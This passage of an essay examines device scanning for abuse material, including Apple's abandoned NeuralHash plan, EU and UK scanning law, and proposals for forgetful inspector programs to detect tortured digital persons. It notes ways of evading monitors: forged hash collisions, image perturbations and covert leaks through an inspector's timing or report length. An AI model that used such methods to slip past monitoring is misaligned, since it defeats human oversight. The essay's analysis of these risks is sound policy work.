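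Critics also reply that police have gained far more data than they have lost. The law professor Peter Swire argued in 2011 that police were living in a golden age of surveillance, because phones record where people go and whom they contact. In one robbery case that reached the US Supreme Court, the FBI had obtained 127 days of location data on a single suspect from his phone companies, a total of 12,898 points. Police can also hack phones, as French and Dutch officers did when they sent a doctored update to users of the encrypted service EncroChat and read drug dealers' messages.

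Which side is right depends on the crime. Location records can place a robber at a shop, but they reveal little about what is in somebody's photo library. They would reveal even less about someone who torments a digital person in his cellar, since they would only show that he was at home.

### How Apple's plan would have worked

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan for client-side scanning on its own devices. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) and a longer security review, Apple (2021), describe the steps:

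1. Child protection organizations give Apple hashes of known abuse images. Apple keeps only those that organizations under at least two different governments have submitted, and builds an encrypted list of them into the phone's operating system.
2. When the user uploads a photo to iCloud, Apple's storage service, the phone first computes a perceptual hash called NeuralHash and compares it with the list. The cryptography hides the result even from the phone.
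3. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", an encrypted record of the result and a low-resolution copy of the picture. It also sends some dummy vouchers, so that Apple can't count an account's matches.
4. Apple can't open any voucher until the account has about 30 matches. It can then open the matching ones but no others.
5. Apple's servers compare the opened copies with the list again, using a second hash that Apple keeps secret, as Educated Guesswork explains. An employee then looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and informs NCMEC.

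Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. It had compared 100 million innocent photos with NCMEC's list and found three false matches, but for safety it assumed a rate of one in a million. If errors are independent, the number of false matches in a library of *N* photos follows a Poisson distribution with an average of *N* / 1,000,000. The chance of reaching the threshold of 30 matches then stays below one in a trillion until the library holds about 5.7 million photos, or more than 150 years of taking 100 photos a day. Without the threshold, an innocent user with 10,000 photos would have a 1% chance of being flagged.

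The privacy group Open Privacy objected that Apple had said almost nothing about its test photos, and that the hash might be less accurate for some kinds of picture. If one person had 100,000 pictures that caused errors at a rate of one in 10,000, their risk of being wrongly flagged would be about one in four million. That is 250,000 times Apple's figure but still small. An employee would also look at the pictures before reporting anyone, so accidental matches were probably not the plan's main weakness.

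Deliberate false matches were a bigger worry. An early version of NeuralHash was already on iPhones, and outsiders took about two weeks to extract it. Within 48 hours of its publication, people had made harmless images with the same hash as a chosen target and released a tool for making more. Someone could send such images to a journalist to get her investigated, but he would also have to get about 30 of them into her iCloud library, beat the secret second hash and fool Apple's reviewer. Hiding an illegal image was easier. Researchers found that almost invisible changes let 99.9% of the images they tested escape detection by perceptual hashes.

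Apple postponed the plan after a month and cancelled it in December 2022, when it also began offering end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, according to Newsmax's *W.Va. Sues Apple Over Child Sex Abuse Material Claims* (2026). With this encryption, only users have the keys. In a letter to a child safety group, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance", and that users could not tell whether a government had redirected the tool to look for political or religious material.

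Apple's decision has drawn criticism and lawsuits. The company made 267 reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Google made 1.47 million and Meta 30.6 million. Until December 2022 Apple could have checked photos on its own servers and chose not to, so encryption doesn't explain the gap. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a class action over the issue, ruling that a 1996 law shields the company (Chawake, 2026, *Judge dismisses $32.8 billion iCloud CSAM lawsuit against Apple*). West Virginia is still suing, and Legal Newsline's *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court* reports that Apple is appealing the case's return to state court.

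### What the two sides disagreed about

Fourteen prominent computer security researchers attacked the whole idea of scanning private devices in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, a senior codebreaker at the intelligence agency GCHQ, defended the idea nine months later. They said they were not speaking for the government.

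Levy and Robinson disagreed most sharply with Abelson and colleagues about whether governments could be kept from adding other material to the list that phones would scan against. Levy and Robinson consider this fairly simple to prevent. Child protection groups around the world could agree on one list, and cryptography could prove that a phone was using only that list. Abelson and colleagues reply that Apple's similar safeguards worked only as long as Apple was willing and able to enforce them, and that two friendly governments could agree to submit the same political images. Apple had already given in to pressure elsewhere, by moving Chinese users' data to a state-owned company's data centres and by removing a Russian opposition voting app from its store.

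Two earlier cases support the critics. In 2009 China ordered computer makers to supply a program called Green Dam with every new PC. It was supposed to block pornography, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong" and reported them to the authorities. A bug let any website its users visited take over their computers. The US government interpreted the Patriot Act, which was passed to fight terrorism, as permission to collect records of ordinary Americans' phone calls in bulk.

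Levy and Robinson point out that a child being groomed by a stranger has no reason to disable a scanner that might warn her. They concede that offenders who trade images with each other would use modified software, but say there are ways to make this harder. Someone tormenting a digital person resembles the traders much more than the child, because he owns the machine and his victim can't choose what software it runs.

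### The law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities order companies to scan users' messages, including encrypted ones. Parliament excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from its version in 2023, and in October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council, where member states negotiate, proposed dropping compulsory scanning, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

A temporary exemption from EU privacy law that allowed companies to scan voluntarily expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament refused to extend it. In July more than 300 members voted to reject a replacement, but they fell short of the absolute majority of 360 required at that stage, as Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains. The new exemption, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028. It doesn't cover messaging services where end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied",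 according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. The words "will be" exclude scanning a message on the phone just before it is encrypted.

Negotiators have also provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The main open questions are whom companies may scan, what they may look for and whether a judge must approve it. Meister (2026) reports in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the Council wants to let companies scan all their users, while Parliament would rather require them to scan suspects. Parliament insists that a judge approve each search and would limit searches to known images. The next round of talks is due on 8 December, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung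 offenbar tricksen*.

The text of British law goes further. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a company to use approved technology to find child abuse material, even in private messages. When the bill was in Parliament, a minister said Ofcom would not use this power on encrypted services until doing so was technically feasible, but the power stayed in the act.

Britain has also used an older law to demand encrypted data directly, secretly ordering Apple in January 2025 to make users' encrypted iCloud data available. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest encryption from British customers. American officials said in August that Britain had backed down, but the Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order covering only British users. The public learns about such orders largely through leaks, so it is hard to tell whether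 a government is keeping to its original purpose.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar demand in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. The court agreed that the order would have affected all users and held that Russian law violated the right to private life. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction by the time of the ruling, so the decision matters more for the states that remain, including Britain. It doesn't directly settle whether client-side scanning is lawful, because a scanner can leave encryption intact. But a scanner on every phone would be hard to defend against the judges' objection to burdening everyone in order to reach a few suspects.

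### A father's photos

In February 2021 a San Francisco father, whom the New York Times called Mark, noticed that his young son's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photos before a video appointment, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photos to Google. Two days later Google closed his account and reported him.

Mark lost his email, his contacts, years of family photos and his phone number, which was also with Google. San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, including his searches, messages and location history. An investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but couldn't reach him, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google was still refusing to restore the account when the journalist Kashmir Hill published the story in August 2022. She also described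 a father in Texas who had much the same experience.

Google flagged Mark's photos with a classifier that looks for new abuse images. A hash list would not have flagged them, because they were new. A human reviewer at Google then failed to see a medical problem in the photos, which did not on their own show why Mark had taken them.

A search for abused emulations would often have the same difficulty. Suppose a man runs his late wife at home, as she had wanted, and a fault in her emulated nerves leaves her in severe pain for a week while a technician corrects it. A monitor that could detect pain would report the man and the technician. If the police paused her in response, the false report would harm the person they meant to help, and she could not object until somebody restarted her.

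### Looking for a run instead of a file

Checking private computers for copies of registered scans would be fairly close to what Apple proposed. It might cause fewer false alarms, because hardly anyone keeps a 100-terabyte file at home, so the software could ignore nearly every file. But the buyer of a stolen scan could defeat the check by encrypting the disk on another machine first.

To find a run, software would have to watch what the computer does, and most of Apple's safeguards would no longer work.

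| Safeguard in Apple's plan | Why it fails for a run |
|---|---|
| The phone looks only for known images | A victim may never have been registered, and a running copy changes as she learns |
| Nothing happens below about 30 matches | One victim on one machine is already a terrible crime |
| A reviewer sees a small copy of the photo | A reviewer may have to look into somebody's mind to tell whether she is suffering |
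| The phone checks only photos on their way to iCloud | An emulation could be inside any program, so the monitor must watch them all |
| Users can avoid the check by turning off iCloud Photos | Offenders would turn it off too, so the monitor must be compulsory |

Losing the threshold may be the worst of these. Because Apple required about 30 matches, it could use a hash that occasionally made mistakes, since an innocent person was unlikely to accumulate that many false matches. Testing the same computer 30 times would not give the same protection, because a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes.

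A monitor that watches every program also needs much more access than Apple's did. Abelson and colleagues warn that a scanner in the operating system could copy all of a device's data, record passwords and turn on its microphone. A criminal or foreign government that broke into such a monitor would gain the same access. The warning applies to private servers too, because Abelson and colleagues count a home file server as a private space, like a phone.

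Digital persons would lose the most privacy, because a monitor that could read the memory of a digital person's computer would be reading her thoughts, including those she never meant to express. A monitor on a human's laptop reads what the owner has typed or saved, so a law made to protect digital persons would put them under closer surveillance than any human has experienced.

Watching only outside signs, such as power use, would be far less intrusive than scanning, but police could do little with the result. Levy and Robinson, who support scanning, explain this problem for AI systems that judge people from metadata, such as whom an account contacts, without giving police any content. Officers would in effect be told that "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy", with no evidence or explanation, and that would almost certainly not justify surveillance or an arrest.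 A classifier that flags a computer because of its electricity use would give them no more to act on.

### Does graver harm justify a wider search?

Courts let the state search more widely when the danger is greater. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the US Supreme Court banned police roadblocks set up to look for drugs, but said that police could almost certainly use one to stop an imminent terrorist attack. Under European law, an intrusion must be necessary and proportionate, which also depends partly on how serious a harm it is meant to prevent. A sadist with a fast computer could inflict centuries of torture on a digital person in a year. If any crime justifies searching many innocent people's computers, this one probably does.

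But however terrible the torture is, it can't justify a search that is unlikely to find the victims. The worst offenders would have the strongest reason to use an old or modified computer that is unmonitored, and to keep it offline. Compulsory monitoring of ordinary computers would then put hundreds of millions of people under surveillance and mostly expose careless offenders.

The seriousness of the crime is a better argument for searching suspects sooner. If a seized customer list shows that a man bought a scan, a judge could reasonably allow police to search his house that night on evidence too weak to justify a search for stolen software. The seriousness of the crime also supports checks on large commercial hosts. These companies already know a good deal about how their customers use hardware, and only the customers have private lives to protect.

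This balance could change if a human emulation one day fits on a home computer and nearly every chip has a monitor that owners can't remove. Evasion would then be difficult, and general monitoring might prevent a great deal of torture. A society would have to choose between leaving some victims undiscovered and letting the state watch every machine, including those that digital persons live on. Better cryptography might make that choice easier, but the existing debate gives little reason to trust a government with unrestricted access.

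### Keeping the search to its purpose

Software that can inspect any program could be redirected to other purposes with one update, so the most reliable safeguard is a tool that can do little beyond its intended task. Abelson and colleagues give the example of copiers that refuse to copy banknotes. A meter that reports only whether a machine constantly keeps thousands of terabytes in memory could help find large emulations, but no government could use it to read a dissident's letters.

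Making searches expensive also helps. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so police had to choose whom to listen to. Some phone systems can also run only a limited number of wiretaps at once. A law on digital persons could similarly require a judge's order for each private machine, cap the number of searches per year, and require police to tell the owner afterwards. It could also bar prosecutors from using evidence of other crimes found in a search, with a narrow exception for threats to life. Police would sometimes have to ignore evidence of tax fraud or drug dealing, but they would have less reason to invent a suspicion of torture to get into someone's computer.

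Lawmakers should also give any such power an expiry date. A 2006 EU directive made phone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications, and the EU's highest court did not strike it down until 2014. The temporary scanning exemption, by contrast, expired in April 2026 because its supporters could not find a majority to extend it. They brought it back less than four months later, but only after accepting that it would not cover encrypted messages.

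## Could private machines be inspected without exposing what is on them?

A monitor that reads everything on a private computer exposes the computer owner's secrets to whoever controls the monitor. Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that would read everything and then forget it.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* tentatively holds that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including private computers. This is partly to prevent abuse, but also because a group of copies might earn its living from knowledge that a single theft would give away, and because dangerous AI systems might need close watching. To protect the privacy of innocent owners, the paper suggests sending in a digital mind with full access to the machine. It would report whether a crime was taking place and discard its memories of everything else. Its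 source code could be public so anyone could check how it worked.

### Copies that forget

The idea began as a way to enforce treaties. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined two countries that distrust each other but want to restrict dangerous technology. Each would contribute copies of emulations it trusted to a joint team, which would look for violations in both countries. An open-source program would protect the team's members from tampering, and each member could independently alert the outside world. Their messages would be public and too short to contain a hidden code. Operators would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they couldn't take military secrets home.

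Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) applies a similar idea to ordinary policing. In the book, a "spur" is a copy of an emulation that does a short task and then ends or retires. The chapter *Rules* describes an isolated police spur that looks through private data in detail. If it finds nothing illegal, it ends, and outsiders learn only that it found nothing. The book also describes a "safe" that holds two spurs and lets out a single bit, a yes or a no. Inside the safe, an owner's spur could show a police spur everything, and only the verdict would come out.

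An inspector of this kind would herself be a digital person, and each inspection would end with her being deleted or losing her recent memories. Hanson expects emulations to see such an ending as something they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Philosophers disagree about a related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that she dies. A government should therefore use only volunteers, or ordinary software if it can do the job.

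### One inspection

Suppose police find a man's name on a seized list of scan buyers, and a judge lets them inspect his private server. The inspection might go like this:

1. The police bring an approved inspector program in a sealed computer. Its only output is a lamp that can turn green or red.
2. Technicians disconnect the server from any network and plug in the sealed computer, which takes control of the server and reads its disks and memory.
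3. After exactly one hour, the lamp lights up.
4. If it is green, the technicians wipe the sealed computer while the owner watches, and leave.
5. If it is red, they pause any run, save its state and ask the judge for a full search.

The owner would have good reason to distrust a program that the police wrote. Bostrom and Shulman discuss the same problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements between rivals. The rivals could build one together, but the more skilled party might hide a function in it that the other couldn't find. They suggest that the less skilled party could design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, provided the less skilled party can build one that works. Most owners couldn't write an inspection program, so a privacy organisation might write one for them and let the police test it. The same design could be used for every search in the country.

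Publishing the code lets outside experts look for hidden functions, and attestation can show that the sealed computer is running the published version. This works well for ordinary software, but if the inspector is an emulation or a large neural network, the published file is mostly numbers, and nobody can tell from them how it will behave. Shulman suggests giving copies of the inspector exhaustive psychological tests and placing them in staged situations while observing their software. Copies made from the same saved state start with the same loyalties, so the results should apply to all of them. Hanson adds that emulations who can't distinguish a simulation from reality will be especially reliable in unusual situations, because they will suspect a test.

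The owner could also show the inspector a simulation of an empty computer. The sealed computer therefore has to control the actual hardware, which is hard to arrange without a visit.

The report has to be extremely short because a dishonest inspector could hide information in a longer one. A sentence of 54 letters and spaces can carry a 256-bit encryption key. The lamp must also light up at a fixed time, because an inspector that could choose any second of the hour to answer could leak almost 12 bits through its timing. Repeated visits are also risky, since 20 yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among a million. The judge's order would have to fix both the question and the number of inspections.

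With these precautions, the owner needs to know that the sealed computer has no radio or other hidden output and that the technicians have wiped it, but he doesn't have to trust the inspector to forget. He could keep the computer if the inspector is ordinary software, but not if she is a digital person, because the police can't leave her with a man they suspect of torture.

A red lamp would not be enough to convict anybody, because a court needs evidence that the defence can examine. A full search would then follow, and it would expose most of what the inspector was supposed to keep private. Innocent owners are therefore well protected only if the inspector makes very few false accusations.

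### What the inspector would look for

Recognising a human emulation may be easier than telling whether she is suffering. Philosophers have proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent (AMP) to prevent suffering in digital minds even though there is no agreed theory of consciousness. Developers would create advanced digital systems only if they had good reason to think the systems would have experiences like ours. They would then monitor the systems and keep them out of states associated with suffering.

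The first part rests on a thought experiment. Scientists replace a woman's neurons, one by one, with chips that do the same job, while she looks at a red apple. Suppose that by the end she sees green. Her experience must have changed at some point, and the scientists could switch the apple between red and green for her by swapping no more than a tenth of her brain. Yet she would keep saying that nothing had changed, because her brain would be working the same way throughout. Supporters of AMP find it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice this. They conclude that if gradual replacements like these could turn a normal human brain into a digital one, the two have similar experiences. Somebody who thinks that consciousness depends on living tissue may just accept the odd result.

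A faithful emulation of a healthy person might well pass this test. The inspector could then look for the signs that accompany human suffering, including what the digital person says, how she behaves, and patterns of brain activity that neuroscientists have linked to it. *Rules* suggests that even shallow mind reading could help the law detect pain, intent and lies.

AMP is a rule for developers who want to avoid causing suffering, but an inspector would often be dealing with someone who wants to cause it. If the buyer of the stolen scan had altered the woman's brain so that she could not scream or report pain, it would no longer work like a normal human brain. The inspector could infer little about what she felt from the argument about the apple.

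Acting could also mislead the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman would let a contented digital actor play a character in agony, as human actors do. They would not allow a performance in which the actor's mind creates a character so detailed that the character really suffers. An inspector that judged by screams would mistake the first performance for real suffering. Asking the actor whether she was all right might not reveal the suffering character in the second.

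Checking consent is no easier. A digital person may be in severe pain because she is running a marathon she entered freely. Another may be calm but have agreed to her situation only because someone edited her. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds when others can engineer it, and they suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes. An inspector could start a saved state of the woman from before the buyer acquired her and ask whether she would have agreed to this. But that would create another run of her, so she should have a say in what happens to that run afterwards.

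The inspector would also find programs that weren't running. In an online discussion about the torture of emulations, one participant doubted that anyone could find out whether code was "torturous" without torturing someone. It would be safer to examine programs already running and to check stored scans only against records of ownership and consent.

### Other questions for the same inspector

An inspector with full access can look for any crime, and supporters of such inspection already have other crimes in mind. Bostrom and Shulman say the law might have to regulate minimum wages, worker safety, gambling, prostitution and drugs inside computers once most people live and work there. Changing what an inspector looks for could be as simple as adding political material to a client-side scanner's list.

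Making the inspector forget private data offers no protection against a government that makes dissent a crime. If the government asks whether a banned organisation's members are on the machine, a truthful yes gives the police all they need, even if the inspector discards every family photo and private letter.

Shulman saw this danger in his own proposal. Copies of a loyal emulation could staff a whole police force, perhaps one for every other resident, and be replaced with fresh copies before their views had time to change. He thought such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". His treaty scheme offers some protection because rival countries staff the team and each member can raise the alarm. A domestic version could include inspectors chosen by the courts, opposition parties and digital persons themselves, but a government that already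 controlled all of these groups could choose the whole team.

### Surprise inspections for everyone

Another participant in the online discussion proposed an "anti-torture Association" that anyone willing to follow its rules could join. Members would deal only with one another and accept random surprise inspections of their computers. The association would expel anyone who mistreated emulations, and it would use violence to stop outsiders from acquiring the technology to make them.

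A critic compared this to an association against domestic abuse whose inspectors could arrive at any time to check how members treated their children, spouses, elderly relatives and pets. The association would forcibly stop non-members from living with another person or keeping a pet. When someone replied that governments already work much like this, the critic answered that police need evidence before they enter a home, and that knowing an inspector may come at any time is a much greater burden.

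The forgetful inspector weakens this comparison, because a family would mind a visitor less if she remembered nothing and couldn't tell anyone what she had seen. But people would still have to let her in whenever she came and trust that nobody had changed her question.

Random visits would also have to be very frequent to help a victim who runs faster than human speed. If they came once a year on average, a newly started run would last a year on average before an inspection. At 260 times human speed, the woman would experience that year as 260 years. Daily inspections would cut the average wait to about 260 days of her time. But if a country inspected 100 million computers every day and the inspector wrongly flagged one in a million of them, about 100 innocent owners would face a full search each day.

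An undeclared machine would escape all of this. A member of the association could show inspectors a clean computer in his study and keep the woman on another in his cellar. To prevent that, the association would have to know about every computer capable of running an emulation. Hanson similarly says that regulating copying worldwide would need strong surveillance that is "hard to manage".

### Proofs that reveal little

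Cryptography might let an owner show that his machine complied with the law without letting an inspector examine it. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021) surveys several methods. The most relevant is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

He illustrates the principle with two cups of balls. Alice wants to prove to Bob that both cups hold the same number without telling him what it is. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket and announces the total it will hold after she pours in either cup. Bob picks a cup at random, she pours it in, and they count. If the cups hold different numbers, her announcement can be right for at most one of them, so Bob has at least an even chance of catching her. After 20 such tests with new secret numbers, her chance of cheating undetected would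 be about one in a million, as long as she couldn't change what was in the cups between tests. Bob still wouldn't know how many balls each cup held.

An owner could instead prove mathematically that his server had passed inspection. He would publish a cryptographic hash of everything on the server, run the approved inspector program himself, and produce a proof that the program had found no crime in the data matching that hash. Police would never see the data, and they would not have to erase an inspector's memory.

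However, the proof covers only the data the owner chose to hash, so he could hash a clean disk and leave out another server. One efficient kind of proof also needs a setup that leaves behind secret data, which specialists call "toxic waste". Anyone who kept this data could forge proofs and might sell them to people with stolen scans. A newer kind avoids this weakness, but in 2018 its proofs were about a thousand times as large.

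Zero-knowledge proofs might do more to restrain the police. Garfinkel describes a protocol by Joshua Kroll for institutions that use an algorithm to decide whom to search or audit. The people affected can verify that an independent body approved the algorithm, without learning its details. That body can verify that the institution is using the approved algorithm, without seeing anyone's personal data. If the police chose which computers to inspect this way, it would be harder for them to use inspections against their critics.

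Functional encryption comes closer to an inspection limited to one question, because it lets investigators compute a particular fact about encrypted files, such as whether they contain restricted material, and learn nothing else. Each question needs its own key, and whoever holds the master key can create more. If a government held it, the old risk would return, because officials could make a key for a new question whenever they liked.

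Several organisations could instead share the work through secure multiparty computation, in which parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Danish farmers used this in 2008 for a sugar beet auction with more than 1,000 bidders, who learned the winning bids but not the others. For an inspection, the owner would split the data into pieces that reveal nothing individually and give one piece each to a court, the police, a privacy group and an association of digital persons. Some versions keep the data private as long as at least one of these organisations is honest.

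When Garfinkel wrote, the method made training an AI model take about 1,000 times as long. That slowdown might be acceptable for checking a few files against a register of stolen scans, but it would be a heavy burden when monitoring a running brain. He also thought it was too early to predict that any of these technologies would be as transformative as earlier advances in cryptography.

### Searching the people who live there

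A private server may hold lawful digital persons who have nothing to do with its owner's crimes. If it holds 1,000 of them and one stolen copy, an inspector that reads the server's whole memory reads the minds of all 1,000 as well as the copy's.

Bostrom and Shulman think the law may have to restrict what a powerful AI does even in its own thoughts, because it might create conscious beings within its mind and abuse them there. Most digital persons in the sense used here would be no more able to do this than the humans they came from. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on. They accept that there can be practical reasons to treat such beings differently, but a government that never searched human minds would need a very good reason to search digital minds routinely.

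Forgetting may not fully answer this objection. Bostrom and Shulman themselves suggest that an AI able to work out someone's inner thoughts from her public behaviour might violate her privacy "merely by thinking". An inspector that reads those thoughts directly would seem to violate it at least as much, even if it remembers nothing an hour later. People usually object to a stranger reading their diary even if he tells no one.

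The inspector could often avoid reading minds by checking how much control each digital person has over her life. It could test whether she can pause herself, contact someone outside and refuse to let others copy her. It could then ask her in private whether she wanted help. If she said no, and the storage records showed no sign that anyone kept resetting or editing her, the inspector would usually have no reason to inspect further.

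The woman on the buyer's server would fail the test of control, and the storage records might show resets that she couldn't remember. The inspector could turn the lamp red based on that evidence without reading any of her thoughts.
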